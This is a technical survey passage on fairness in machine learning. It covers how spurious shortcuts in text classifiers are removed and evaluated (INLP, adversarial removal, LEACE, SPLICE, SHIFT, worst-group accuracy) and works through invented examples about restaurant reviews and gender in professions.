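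DFR was the best method on CivilComments, but on MNLI it lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%. Product of experts did much better on MNLI. It trains a small model on the spurious patterns alone and combines its predictions with the main model's during training, so the main model gains less from learning those patterns. A weighted version raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, but reached only 64.7% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that retraining the final layer, as DFR does, is enough when the shortcuts are all correlated with one label, as identity terms are with toxicity, but not when they are spread over three labels.

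Repeating the edits after a repair shows how much the model still relies on the concept. In BERT, DFR reduced the average drop in probability by 62%. Product of experts reduced it by 52%, with far more variation between runs. A substantial part of the effect remained after either repair.

Product of experts also affected toxic and harmless comments differently. With the discovered rules, the classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about each of the eight identities than it did on average with patterns from three simpler searches, and its accuracy on these comments was up to 6.1 points higher. But it missed more toxic comments about each identity, and its accuracy on those was up to 5.9 points lower.

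## Removing a concept from a model's representation, and why probes mislead

Some concepts are hard to edit out of a text. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns from biographies, the remaining words still revealed gender. Instead of editing the text, several methods therefore change the representation, the list of numbers that a model computes for a text and passes to its final layer. If those numbers carry no information about the concept, the final layer cannot use it. But it is hard to tell which information in the numbers belongs to the concept and which to the task.

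### What a probe measures

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept label from the representation. To probe a sentiment classifier for food, a researcher freezes it, collects its representation of each review, and trains a logistic regression to predict from these representations whether the review mentions food. High accuracy means that a simple rule can recover the concept label. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, the model still may not rely on the concept for its predictions.

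A probe can predict a concept accurately even when the representation doesn't contain it. Suppose the representation of each of the 1,000 restaurant reviews records only its sentiment. A probe can then predict "mentions food" for every positive review and "no food" for every negative one, and be right about 400 + 300 = 700 of them, or 70%. If the concept and the task label agreed in 80% of the texts, the same probe would score 80%, still without any information about food. So a probe accuracy of 80% after a repair doesn't show that the repair failed.

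Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier only on MNLI sentence pairs without negation words, so it had no reason to represent negation. They then trained probes for negation on datasets with different levels of agreement between negation and contradiction. With 50% agreement, which means no correlation when the labels are balanced, the probe scored about 50%. Its accuracy rose with the level of agreement, although the representation stayed the same.

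Control tasks, a common safeguard, do not help here. Researchers give each word a random label and check whether the probe can learn those labels too, which would show that it memorises words. But random labels are not correlated with sentiment, so a food probe that relies on sentiment would pass.

Probes also pick up correlated features when the concept is present. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the internal activity of an image classifier. For each object, such as a horse, they then trained a second probe, using only images without a horse, to detect the ones the first probe had wrongly flagged. The second probes still averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the original objects, compared with 81% for the first probes and 50% for guessing.

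The problem shows up when probes are tested on new data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes predicted writers' language proficiency from their texts. Average agreement with the true grades, where 1 is perfect, was 0.587 on texts from the collections used for training and 0.379 on texts from new ones. The paper attributes the drop to correlates of proficiency such as topic and language.

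Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, are more optimistic. They generated about 382,000 sentences with known sentiment, subject area, tense and voice, and varied the correlation between two of these concepts. Probes detected the concepts equally well until the correlation exceeded about 0.5 (75% agreement for balanced labels), then got worse. Mueller and colleagues conclude that, with the best methods, correlated concepts may be a concern only when the correlation is nearly complete. This is reassuring for detecting concepts in simple sentences. Removing a concept also requires the probe to find the right direction, which it can fail to do even when it classifies every text correctly.

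### Repeated projection

Iterative null-space projection (INLP) uses probes to remove a concept. It starts by training a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, w. INLP then removes whatever part of each representation z lies in that direction:

z′ = z − (w · z)w, where w has length 1.

The probe now gives every text the same score. Another probe may still find the concept in the remaining directions, so INLP trains a new one, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing.

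Removing a concept this way works as intended only if each probe's direction represents that concept alone. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a representation of two numbers, one for a person's profession and one for gender. The figures below are invented. Positive profession scores mean surgeon, and positive gender scores mean male.

| Group | People | Profession score | Gender score | Profession score after one projection |
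|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 40 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Female surgeons | 10 | 2 | −3 | 2.8 |
| Male nurses | 10 | −2 | 3 | −2.8 |
| Female nurses | 40 | −2 | −1 | −1.2 |

A gender probe can give weight to the profession score even when the gender score alone identifies everyone's gender. A max-margin classifier chooses the boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples, and logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough on data that a line can separate. With the gender score alone, the people nearest the boundary are the male surgeons and female nurses, at a distance of 1. Their profession matches the correlation, so giving profession some weight moves them further from the boundary. The best direction gives profession half as much weight as gender, which puts everyone at a distance of 1.79 and keeps the probe 100% accurate.

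Removing the tilted direction mixes the two features. Male and female surgeons had the same profession score before the projection, but afterwards the men have 1.2 and the women 2.8. A man and a woman whose biographies only weakly suggest surgery might each have a profession score of 0.5, with gender scores of 3 and −3. The projection would move his profession score to −0.8 and hers to 1.6. A classifier that uses only the profession score would treat them alike before the projection, but label him a nurse and her a surgeon afterwards.

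Another round of INLP removes the remaining profession score too. The sign of that score still predicts gender correctly for 80 of the 100 people, so INLP finds a probe that beats guessing and removes its direction. The representation had only two directions, so everyone now has the same scores.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the tilt occurs whenever the task features can separate the concept label among the examples nearest the boundary of an ideal probe. They assume that the model stores task features and concept features separately, and that the concept features alone can predict the concept label perfectly. Both assumptions favour INLP, since real representations are messier. They also prove that later projections cannot undo the mixing from the first one. In the extreme case where the probe puts all its weight on the task features, the first projection damages those features and leaves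 the concept features intact.

### INLP on clean classifiers

To test this on real models, Kumar and colleagues needed classifiers that did not use the concept, so that a good removal method would have nothing to remove. A clean classifier in this sense trains on texts in which the concept takes only one value. They fine-tuned RoBERTa this way on three tasks:

| Dataset | Task | Concept | Texts for the clean classifier |
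|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Contradiction or not | Negation words | No negation |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender | Women only |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment of a tweet | Author's race, inferred from dialect and location | White authors only |

They froze each classifier and ran about 20 rounds of INLP, using probe data with different levels of agreement between concept and task label. On MNLI, the classifiers' accuracy fell to chance at every level except 50% agreement, where there was no correlation. On the two Twitter datasets, which also have two equally common labels, it fell below 60%. Accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

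The standard defence is to stop early, and INLP's developers suggest stopping when task accuracy begins to drop. Kumar and colleagues tested this on synthetic texts where the task was to detect number words such as "fifteen" and the concept was text length. They added or removed the filler word "pad" to change the length, then measured how much the classifier's probability changed. When the length and task labels agreed on 80% of texts, accuracy first dropped after a few rounds of removal. By then, changing the length moved the probability by about 25 percentage points. The original classifier had ignored length, so stopping at that point would have introduced a new shortcut.

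Freezing the classifier makes the test harsh because its weights no longer fit the altered representation. Developers would normally retrain the final layer. When Kumar and colleagues retrained it after every round, accuracy fell less, but still by more than 20% on MNLI, Twitter-AAE and the synthetic texts when agreement exceeded 80%. With early stopping, the synthetic classifier again remained dependent on length, by about 10 points.

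These results also undermine amnesic probing, which uses INLP to test whether a model relies on a concept. The researcher removes the concept and treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that the model was using it. But accuracy also dropped for classifiers that did not use the concept, so the method would have led to the wrong conclusion about them.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial removal trains a model to keep the concept out of its representation. A shared encoder produces the representation, and two classifiers use it, one to predict the task label and the other, the probe, to predict the concept. The probe learns to predict the concept, while the encoder learns to help the task classifier and hinder the probe. In practice, developers insert a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the probe. This layer passes the representation to the probe unchanged but flips the sign of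 the gradient that comes back, which trains the encoder to make the concept harder for the probe to predict.

A probe can be equally accurate on two encoders even though only one of them has removed the concept. Suppose the representation is a single number, and an encoder based purely on profession gives 1 to male surgeons, 3 to female surgeons, −1 to female nurses and −3 to male nurses. If the encoder adds half a point for men and subtracts half a point for women, the numbers become 1.5, 2.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The four groups are still in the same order, so a probe that picks a cutoff has exactly the same accuracy as before. But the cases closest to the boundary between surgeons and nurses are now farther from it, at a distance of 1.5 instead of 1, or 1.34 after rescaling the weights to their original length. The task classifier therefore benefits from gender, although the probe's accuracy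 hasn't changed. Kumar and colleagues prove this in general. With further assumptions about the examples nearest the boundary, they also prove that the encoder that keeps some of the concept does better on the combined training objective.

In their experiments, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation in MNLI but left a substantial amount, and it made no significant difference on either Twitter dataset. None of the adversarial signal strengths they tried, from 0.00001 to 2, removed the shortcut completely. On MNLI, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at roughly the level of agreement between the two labels. That is the accuracy expected from task information alone, so it did not reveal that the shortcut remained.

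Adversarial training also introduced shortcuts. When Kumar and colleagues started from a clean MNLI classifier, its reliance on negation grew during adversarial training. The same happened on the synthetic texts after they added random errors to the labels, but without those errors, neither ordinary nor adversarial training produced a shortcut. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the problem on the synthetic texts.

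### The spuriousness score and the sanity check

Since probe accuracy is a poor guide, Kumar and colleagues measure what the classifier does on the minority groups, where a shortcut leads to mistakes. The spuriousness score of a classifier f is

ψ(f) = |1 − A(f) ÷ A*|,

where A(f) is its accuracy on the minority groups and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same texts. If the clean classifier gets 80% of them right and f gets 60%, the score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. The comparison allows for minority texts that are hard to classify for other reasons, which minority-group accuracy alone does not.

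To validate the score, Kumar and colleagues compared it with the effect of directly changing the length of the synthetic texts. Across adversarially trained classifiers, the correlation between the two measures was 0.83 when 10% of the labels were wrong and 0.95 when 30% were wrong. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The reported p-value for the first correlation, 0.04, implies only about six data points, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.98. Length is also a much simpler concept than gender or food.

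The score has other limits. A classifier that guesses at random gets 50% on the minority groups, so against a clean accuracy of 80% its score is 0.375, which is worse than the shortcut classifier's. An auditor also needs to check accuracy on the majority groups. The clean classifier can be a poor standard too. If it was trained only on the 500 restaurant reviews that aren't about food, it had half as much training data, 60% of it negative, and no reviews about food. If the task requires the concept, as with the word overlap that Joshi and colleagues tried to erase, a classifier that ignores the concept is the wrong standard.

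Kumar and colleagues also propose a sanity check for any removal method. When applied to a classifier that doesn't use the concept, the method should return one that still doesn't use it and is just as accurate. For the restaurant data, an auditor could train a classifier on the 500 reviews without food, apply the removal method using all 1,000 reviews, and check whether accuracy drops or mentions of food begin to affect the predictions. A method that fails this check is unsafe to use on a classifier whose shortcuts are unknown, though passing doesn't guarantee that the method will remove a real shortcut.

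### What LEACE guarantees

Defenders of erasure can reply that INLP is a poor eraser. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) agree in *LEACE* that it does needless damage. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, calculates the smallest change to the representation, measured by average squared distance, that stops every linear classifier from detecting the concept. It does this without training a probe or repeating the process.

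The guarantee holds because linear classifiers cannot detect a concept if, and only if, the average representation is the same for texts with and without it. Equal averages are enough because replacing each text's representation with its group's average cannot increase a linear classifier's average loss under the standard training losses, which are convex. If the two averages are equal, this replacement gives every text the same representation, so the original classifier can do no better than one that gives every text the same answer.

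LEACE makes the averages equal in four steps:

1. Rescale the representation so that it varies equally in every direction and its numbers are uncorrelated, which is called whitening.
2. Find the direction in which the rescaled numbers are correlated with the concept label.
3. Remove that direction.
4. Undo the rescaling.

The edited representation is r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ), where μ is the average representation, W whitens its input, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and P keeps only the part correlated with the concept.

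For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE removes a single direction. To remove part of speech, a concept with 18 values, from one layer of BERT, LEACE took out 17 dimensions, while INLP took out 360 in 20 rounds and a probe could still detect the concept. The choice of method also changed which layer appeared to rely most on part of speech. Erasing it reduced accuracy most at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with LEACE.

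On the Bias in Bios dataset, erasing gender with LEACE lowered accuracy at predicting professions from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting undid about two thirds of the improvement, even though no linear classifier could still detect gender in the data used for the erasure.

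### Erasing a correlated concept

This can happen with the restaurant reviews. Suppose the representation has two numbers, a sentiment score of 1 or −1 and a food score of 1 or −1. The average sentiment score is 0.6 for reviews that mention food and −0.2 for the others, because a larger share of the food reviews are positive. LEACE has to make these averages equal. It gives every review the same food score and changes the sentiment scores as follows.

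| Group | Reviews | Sentiment score before | Sentiment score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, positive | 400 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Food, negative | 100 | −1 | −1.4 |
| No food, positive | 200 | 1 | 1.4 |
| No food, negative | 300 | −1 | −0.6 |

The average is now 0.2 with and without food. A logistic regression trained to detect food learns nothing and scores 50%, so a probe would suggest that the removal worked completely. But guessing "food" whenever the score is above zero gives the correct answer for 700 of the 1,000 reviews. Among the positive reviews, the score identifies every mention of food, since it is 0.6 with food and 1.4 without. A sentiment classifier that used only the first number, and so ignored food, now gives food reviews lower scores than other reviews with the same sentiment. LEACE therefore fails the sanity check here, although its guarantee still holds.

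He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if the concept and the task label are correlated, no representation can hide the concept from linear classifiers both overall and within each task label while keeping any linear information about the task. In the example, if food made no difference to the average score within each sentiment, food reviews would still have a higher average overall, because more of them are positive. Making the overall averages equal would require food to change the average score within at least one sentiment.

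This shift also makes the task harder. Erasure reduces the distance between the majority groups (positive food reviews and negative reviews without food) from 2 points to 1.2, and increases the distance between the minority groups from 2 to 2.8. In general, He and colleagues show that an initial distance d between the task labels becomes (1 − β)d for the majority groups and (1 + β)d for the minority groups. Here β is the share of positive texts among those with the concept minus the share among those without it, which is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for food.

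Balancing the data before fitting the eraser avoids the conflict. If the same share of reviews is positive whether or not they mention food, the average sentiment score is the same in both groups, and LEACE leaves the score unchanged. This fits the INLP results on MNLI, where erasure reduced a clean classifier to guessing except when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated. However, balancing discards data and may leave few texts in the smallest groups.

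In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduce SPLICE, a method that keeps LEACE's guarantee and also preserves the representation's covariance with the task label. They compared SPLICE with LEACE on biographies, where the task was to recognise professors and the concept was gender, and on online comments, where the task was to detect toxicity and the concept was language. As they strengthened the correlation between concept and task label in the training data, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE in both overall and worst-group accuracy.

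That advantage depends on how developers train the final layer. Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if developers retrain this layer without regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small. SPLICE is more useful when nobody retrains the model. In Llama 3 8B, Holstege and colleagues erased stereotypes that affected whether the model continued a sentence with "he" or "she", and tried to keep factual cues such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". Every eraser they tested removed most of the stereotypes' effect. The factual cues multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0 before erasure, 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLICE.

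He and colleagues instead modify LEACE to remove only the differences that remain among texts with the same task label. In the restaurant example, this would leave the sentiment score unchanged and replace the food score with the value predicted from sentiment. A probe could still reach 70%, but only by using the correlation between sentiment and food.

They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task label was a collapsed lung, and the concept was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. The table shows AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

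| Prediction | Original | LEACE | Erasure within task labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The two methods hid the tube about equally well among patients with the same diagnosis, although LEACE harmed diagnosis prediction more. The figures in the second row favor LEACE, but they don't show how much the images reveal beyond the diagnosis, which by itself predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. An auditor can make the same comparison for text by probing for food separately among positive and negative reviews, so that the probe cannot use sentiment to predict food.

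The chest X-ray data cover a single pair of labels, which are strongly correlated. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly correlated, He and colleagues found that erasing within labels had no significant overall advantage in task performance, although it did help for the most strongly correlated pairs.

Neither version removes information that a nonlinear classifier can use. After LEACE, linear classifiers could barely detect the facial attributes in new images, with average AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Belrose and colleagues limit their claim to linear classifiers and doubt that anyone can block all nonlinear ones without ruining the representation. This limit matters less if a text classifier's final layer is linear and the concept is erased just before it. Erasing the concept earlier leaves nonlinear layers that could recover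 it.

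## Checking a debiased classifier group by group

After LEACE erasure, a classifier can still score food reviews lower than other reviews with the same sentiment, even if no linear probe can detect which reviews are about food, so it is necessary to check the classifier's predictions too. A shortcut causes mistakes mainly in the minority groups, so the most direct check is to measure accuracy separately for each combination of concept and task label. The lowest of these accuracies is the worst-group accuracy.

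### Where the measure comes from

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all the training texts. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out that large groups dominate this average. A model can therefore have a low average loss and still fail on a small group. Sagawa and colleagues found this with BERT on MNLI. They divided the sentence pairs into six groups, according to which of the three task labels a pair had and whether it contained negation. BERT got 82.5% of the test pairs right on average, but only 65.7% in its worst group.

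Their training method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It suits a developer who knows which groups exist but not how common each will be after deployment. If group g makes up a share q_g of the texts and the classifier gets a share A_g of that group right, then

overall accuracy = Σ q_g × A_g.

This weighted average cannot be lower than the smallest A_g, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest overall accuracy that any mix of the same groups could produce.

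At first, group DRO barely changed worst-group accuracy on MNLI, which was 66.4%. A large network can fit nearly every training text, including those in the smallest group, so group DRO had little training loss left to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, group DRO reached 77.7% in the worst group, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training stopped early. Its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 81.4% compared with 82.8%.

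Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argued that much of the problem lies in the final layer. They used bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. An ordinary classifier's accuracy on its worst group was 73.8%, and rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The classifier had learned to recognise the birds but gave the backgrounds too much weight. They proposed DFR, which retrains only the final layer on a small balanced set.

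| Training method | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 65.9% | 92.1% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% | 88.9% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 82.1% | 74.7% | 87.2% | 70.1% |

Ordinary training has the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy on both datasets, so a developer who chose between these models by average accuracy would pick the wrong one each time.

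Higher worst-group accuracy does not prove that the classifier has stopped using the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried DFR on medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy while leaving the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Two repairs of the restaurant classifier

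Suppose that a developer tests a classifier on reviews with the same make-up as the invented set of 1,000, then tries two repairs.

| Group | Reviews | Before repair | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, positive | 400 | 96% | 88% | 74% |
| Food, negative | 100 | 70% | 86% | 72% |
| No food, positive | 200 | 74% | 87% | 73% |
| No food, negative | 300 | 92% | 88% | 75% |

Before either repair, the classifier does much better on the majority groups than on the minority groups, as expected if it uses food as a shortcut. Repair A brings all four groups to about 87%. Repair B also makes the groups' scores nearly equal, but mostly by making the classifier worse on the easy reviews.

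| Measure | Before repair | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 87.8% | 87.6% | 73.9% |
| Average with equal weight for each group | 83.0% | 87.3% | 73.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 70% | 86% | 72% |
| Average minus worst group, in points | 17.8 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Spuriousness score | 0.155 | 0.008 | 0.155 |
| Bias@C, in points | 44 | 3 | 4 |

The unrepaired classifier has slightly higher average accuracy than the one with Repair A. The majority groups contain 700 of the 1,000 reviews, so small losses there outweigh large gains in the minority groups.

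A balanced test set, with equal numbers of texts from each group, removes this advantage. A classifier that relied only on food would score 70% on the original mix and 50% on a balanced one. The developer can get the same result without discarding any reviews by averaging the accuracies of the four groups. On this measure, Repair A gains 4.3 points. But a classifier could still raise this average by improving on three groups without improving on the fourth.

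Bias@C, which compares how food changes accuracy on positive and negative reviews, falls from 44 to 4 under Repair B. Repair B is almost as good as Repair A by that measure alone. The two repairs also look alike on the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, which *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports alongside worst-group accuracy. Even worst-group accuracy rises by 2 points under Repair B.

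The spuriousness score, which compares minority-group accuracy with that of a clean classifier, gives the opposite impression. If the clean classifier gets 86% of the minority groups right, Repair B and the unrepaired classifier both score 0.155, because each gets 218 of the 300 minority reviews right. The unrepaired classifier gets that result because it relies on a shortcut, while Repair B gets it because it has become bad at the task. The four group accuracies distinguish all three classifiers, which no single number does.

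### How many texts each group needs

The worst group is often the smallest, so its accuracy estimate is the least certain. If a classifier gets 70 of 100 texts right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) = 4.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. Repair B's improvement from 70% to 72% could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 900 texts in that group alone. If only a tenth of incoming reviews are negative and mention food, someone would have to label about 9,000 reviews to find them.

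Bias@C combines the uncertainty of all four groups. For Repair A, its margin of error is nearly 10 points either way, so a score of 3 could reflect either no bias or a moderate remaining bias.

Testing both versions on the same texts lets the developer count the changes directly. Suppose Repair A corrects 20 of the negative food reviews and misclassifies four that the classifier used to get right. If the repair made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.15% of the time.

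Picking out the lowest measured accuracy also biases the result downward. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 85% in each of 16 groups, and each group has its own 100 test texts. The lowest of the 16 measured accuracies will be about 79% on average, by chance. With four groups, it will be about 81%. Worst-group accuracies are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of groups. The 16 groups in CivilComments also overlap, since one comment can mention several identities.

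### When gender predicts profession perfectly

Group accuracy is most useful when a model could fit the training data by learning either the task or the concept. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) created this situation using the Bias in Bios dataset. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

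They trained a linear classifier on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and repaired it with a method called SHIFT:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's predictions, and keep those with a large effect. This left 67 features.
2. Have a person inspect the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the words it makes the model more likely to produce, then judge whether the feature is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promoted language associated with women.
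3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original, biased data with those features still off.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
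| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The middle column gives the share of people whose predicted profession matched the one associated with their gender in training. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%. Concept bottleneck probing, the comparison method, classifies a text using only its similarity to a list of concepts.

Together, the first two figures for the unrepaired classifier imply that it correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses. A test set drawn from the biased data would have contained only the first two groups, so the classifier's accuracy on it would have been about 99%.

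SHIFT removed most of the dependence on gender, and retraining recovered most of the remaining accuracy. Retraining could have brought the shortcut back, because any gender information left in the features predicts profession perfectly in the biased data. Refitting a classifier after LEACE undid much of the improvement in this way. SHIFT's result suggests that the person removed most of the features that mattered.

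The repair used no labelled biographies beyond the biased set, which helps when minority examples are missing. Evaluating it did require more labelled biographies, because measuring performance on the worst group takes examples of female professors and male nurses. The test was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because Marks and colleagues designed the dataset and already knew that gender was the problem when they judged the features. SHIFT also cannot remove what the SAE fails to capture, which was between 1% and 15% of the variation in their model's internal activity.

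### Automating the test

A person can read 67 features, but not the features of every SAE that researchers want to compare. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the features instead. After they adjusted the prompt using 60 hand-labelled examples, the model agreed only moderately with the human labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession), and it tended to miss features related to a concept. But filtering the features this way had a limited effect on how the SAEs compared, since scores with and without the filter had a correlation of 0.81.

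Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, dropped the judge altogether. Their spurious correlation removal test trains a separate probe to predict gender, finds the SAE features that contribute most to that probe, and sets them to zero in the biased profession classifier. The score is

S = (A_abl − A_base) ÷ (A_oracle − A_base),

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after removing the features, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label without the bias. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the repair closed the whole gap. By this formula, the SHIFT result on Pythia-70M would score (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. Repair B of the restaurant classifier would score below zero, because its balanced accuracy fell. However, the score uses average accuracy on the balanced set, so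 it can hide one bad group.

The benchmark uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the unwanted concept, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, with sentiment as the unwanted concept. Karvonen and colleagues ran it on more than 200 SAEs of seven types, usually removing 20 features. Matryoshka SAEs did best on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka SAEs learn broad and narrow features together, while other SAEs often split a broad concept into many narrow ones as they grow. Most other types scored worse as the number of features rose from about 4,000 to 65,000. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs disappeared on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents professions and gender less clearly.

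An auditor may find that removing 20 features is enough with one SAE but not with another. SAEBench cannot test whether a person would notice an unexpected shortcut, because its method starts with a probe for the known one, gender.

### Little gender signal and many mistakes

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to choose the features to inspect. The method, CircuitLasso, trains a linear classifier on the SAE features from one layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A person then inspects the features with the largest weights and turns off those related to gender. Selecting the features took 36.5 seconds on Pythia-70M, compared with 257.6 for SHIFT, and 107.4 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908.4. These times exclude the manual inspection, where the saving is smaller because the person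 still reads 59 features on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 71 for SHIFT.

| Model | Repair | Profession accuracy | Gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 50.1% | 75.8% |
| | CircuitLasso, then retraining | 94.2% | 50.6% | 88.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 69.6% | 79.5% | 4.1% |
| | SHIFT | 72.8% | 51.6% | 43.7% |
| | CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.7% | 50.5% |
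| | SHIFT, then retraining | 94.2% | 52.4% | 92.4% |
| | CircuitLasso, then retraining | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 70.8% | 78.2% | 23.4% |
| | SHIFT | 77.1% | 52.8% | 67.9% |
| | CircuitLasso | 81.5% | 50.3% | 69.8% |
| | SHIFT, then retraining | 96.0% | 51.3% | 90.3% |
| | CircuitLasso, then retraining | 96.9% | 50.5% | 91.5% |
| | Trained on balanced data | 95.7% | 50.0% | 90.5% |

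Yin and colleagues say the gender column measures how well gender can be predicted from the classifier's representation. But their figures for the Pythia baselines match those of Marks and colleagues, who measured how often the predicted profession matched gender. The two measures can differ, so small differences in this column mean little.

The results for Gemma-2-2B before retraining resemble Repair B. After SHIFT, the gender figure is 51.6%, close to the ideal, but the classifier gets only 43.7% of its worst group right. Someone who checked only for gender leakage would have approved it. Turning off the features probably shifted the scores, so that the classifier assigned too many people of both genders to the same profession, and retraining fixed this.

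After retraining, CircuitLasso and SHIFT differ by at most 1.2 points in worst-group accuracy. Yin and colleagues report no margins of error, so they reasonably claim a gain in speed but not in accuracy. On Gemma-2-9B, the test can hardly distinguish the methods any more. Concept bottleneck probing reaches a worst-group accuracy of 91.5% and a simple linear probe on SAE features reaches 91.0%, both slightly above the classifier trained on balanced data.

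### Concepts without labels

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups someone has defined. It would miss a shortcut like the actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted in 1% of their training reviews. If 10 of 1,000 test reviews contained such a name, misclassifying all 10 would lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point. If the groups were defined by task label and whether a review mentions food, the 10 mistakes would be spread over four groups, where they would look like ordinary errors.

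Several recent methods debias classifiers without group labels. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, select features by counterfactual reasoning and reweight the training texts. In some cases, their method is competitive with methods that use group labels. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry*, describe unwanted concepts in ordinary language and remove the matching part of each text's representation. They report that this improves worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by more than 20% over ordinary training. Their method can also infer unlabelled unwanted concepts.

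Methods that find groups automatically still need labels when checking the result. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) finds groups in image data automatically, but its main measure is still accuracy on groups defined in advance. A good score shows that the method can find a shortcut researchers already know about, but it is less certain that it would find a new one in another dataset. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that two causal explanations can fit the same training data but differ on which feature will remain reliable. Choosing between them requires outside information, such as group labels or edited texts.

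### A second shortcut in place of the first

A classifier that can no longer use one shortcut may rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* calls this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Most of the direct evidence comes from images. *BiasEdit* (2026) describes a test of recognising smiling in photographs of faces, using training data that linked smiling to being both female and young.

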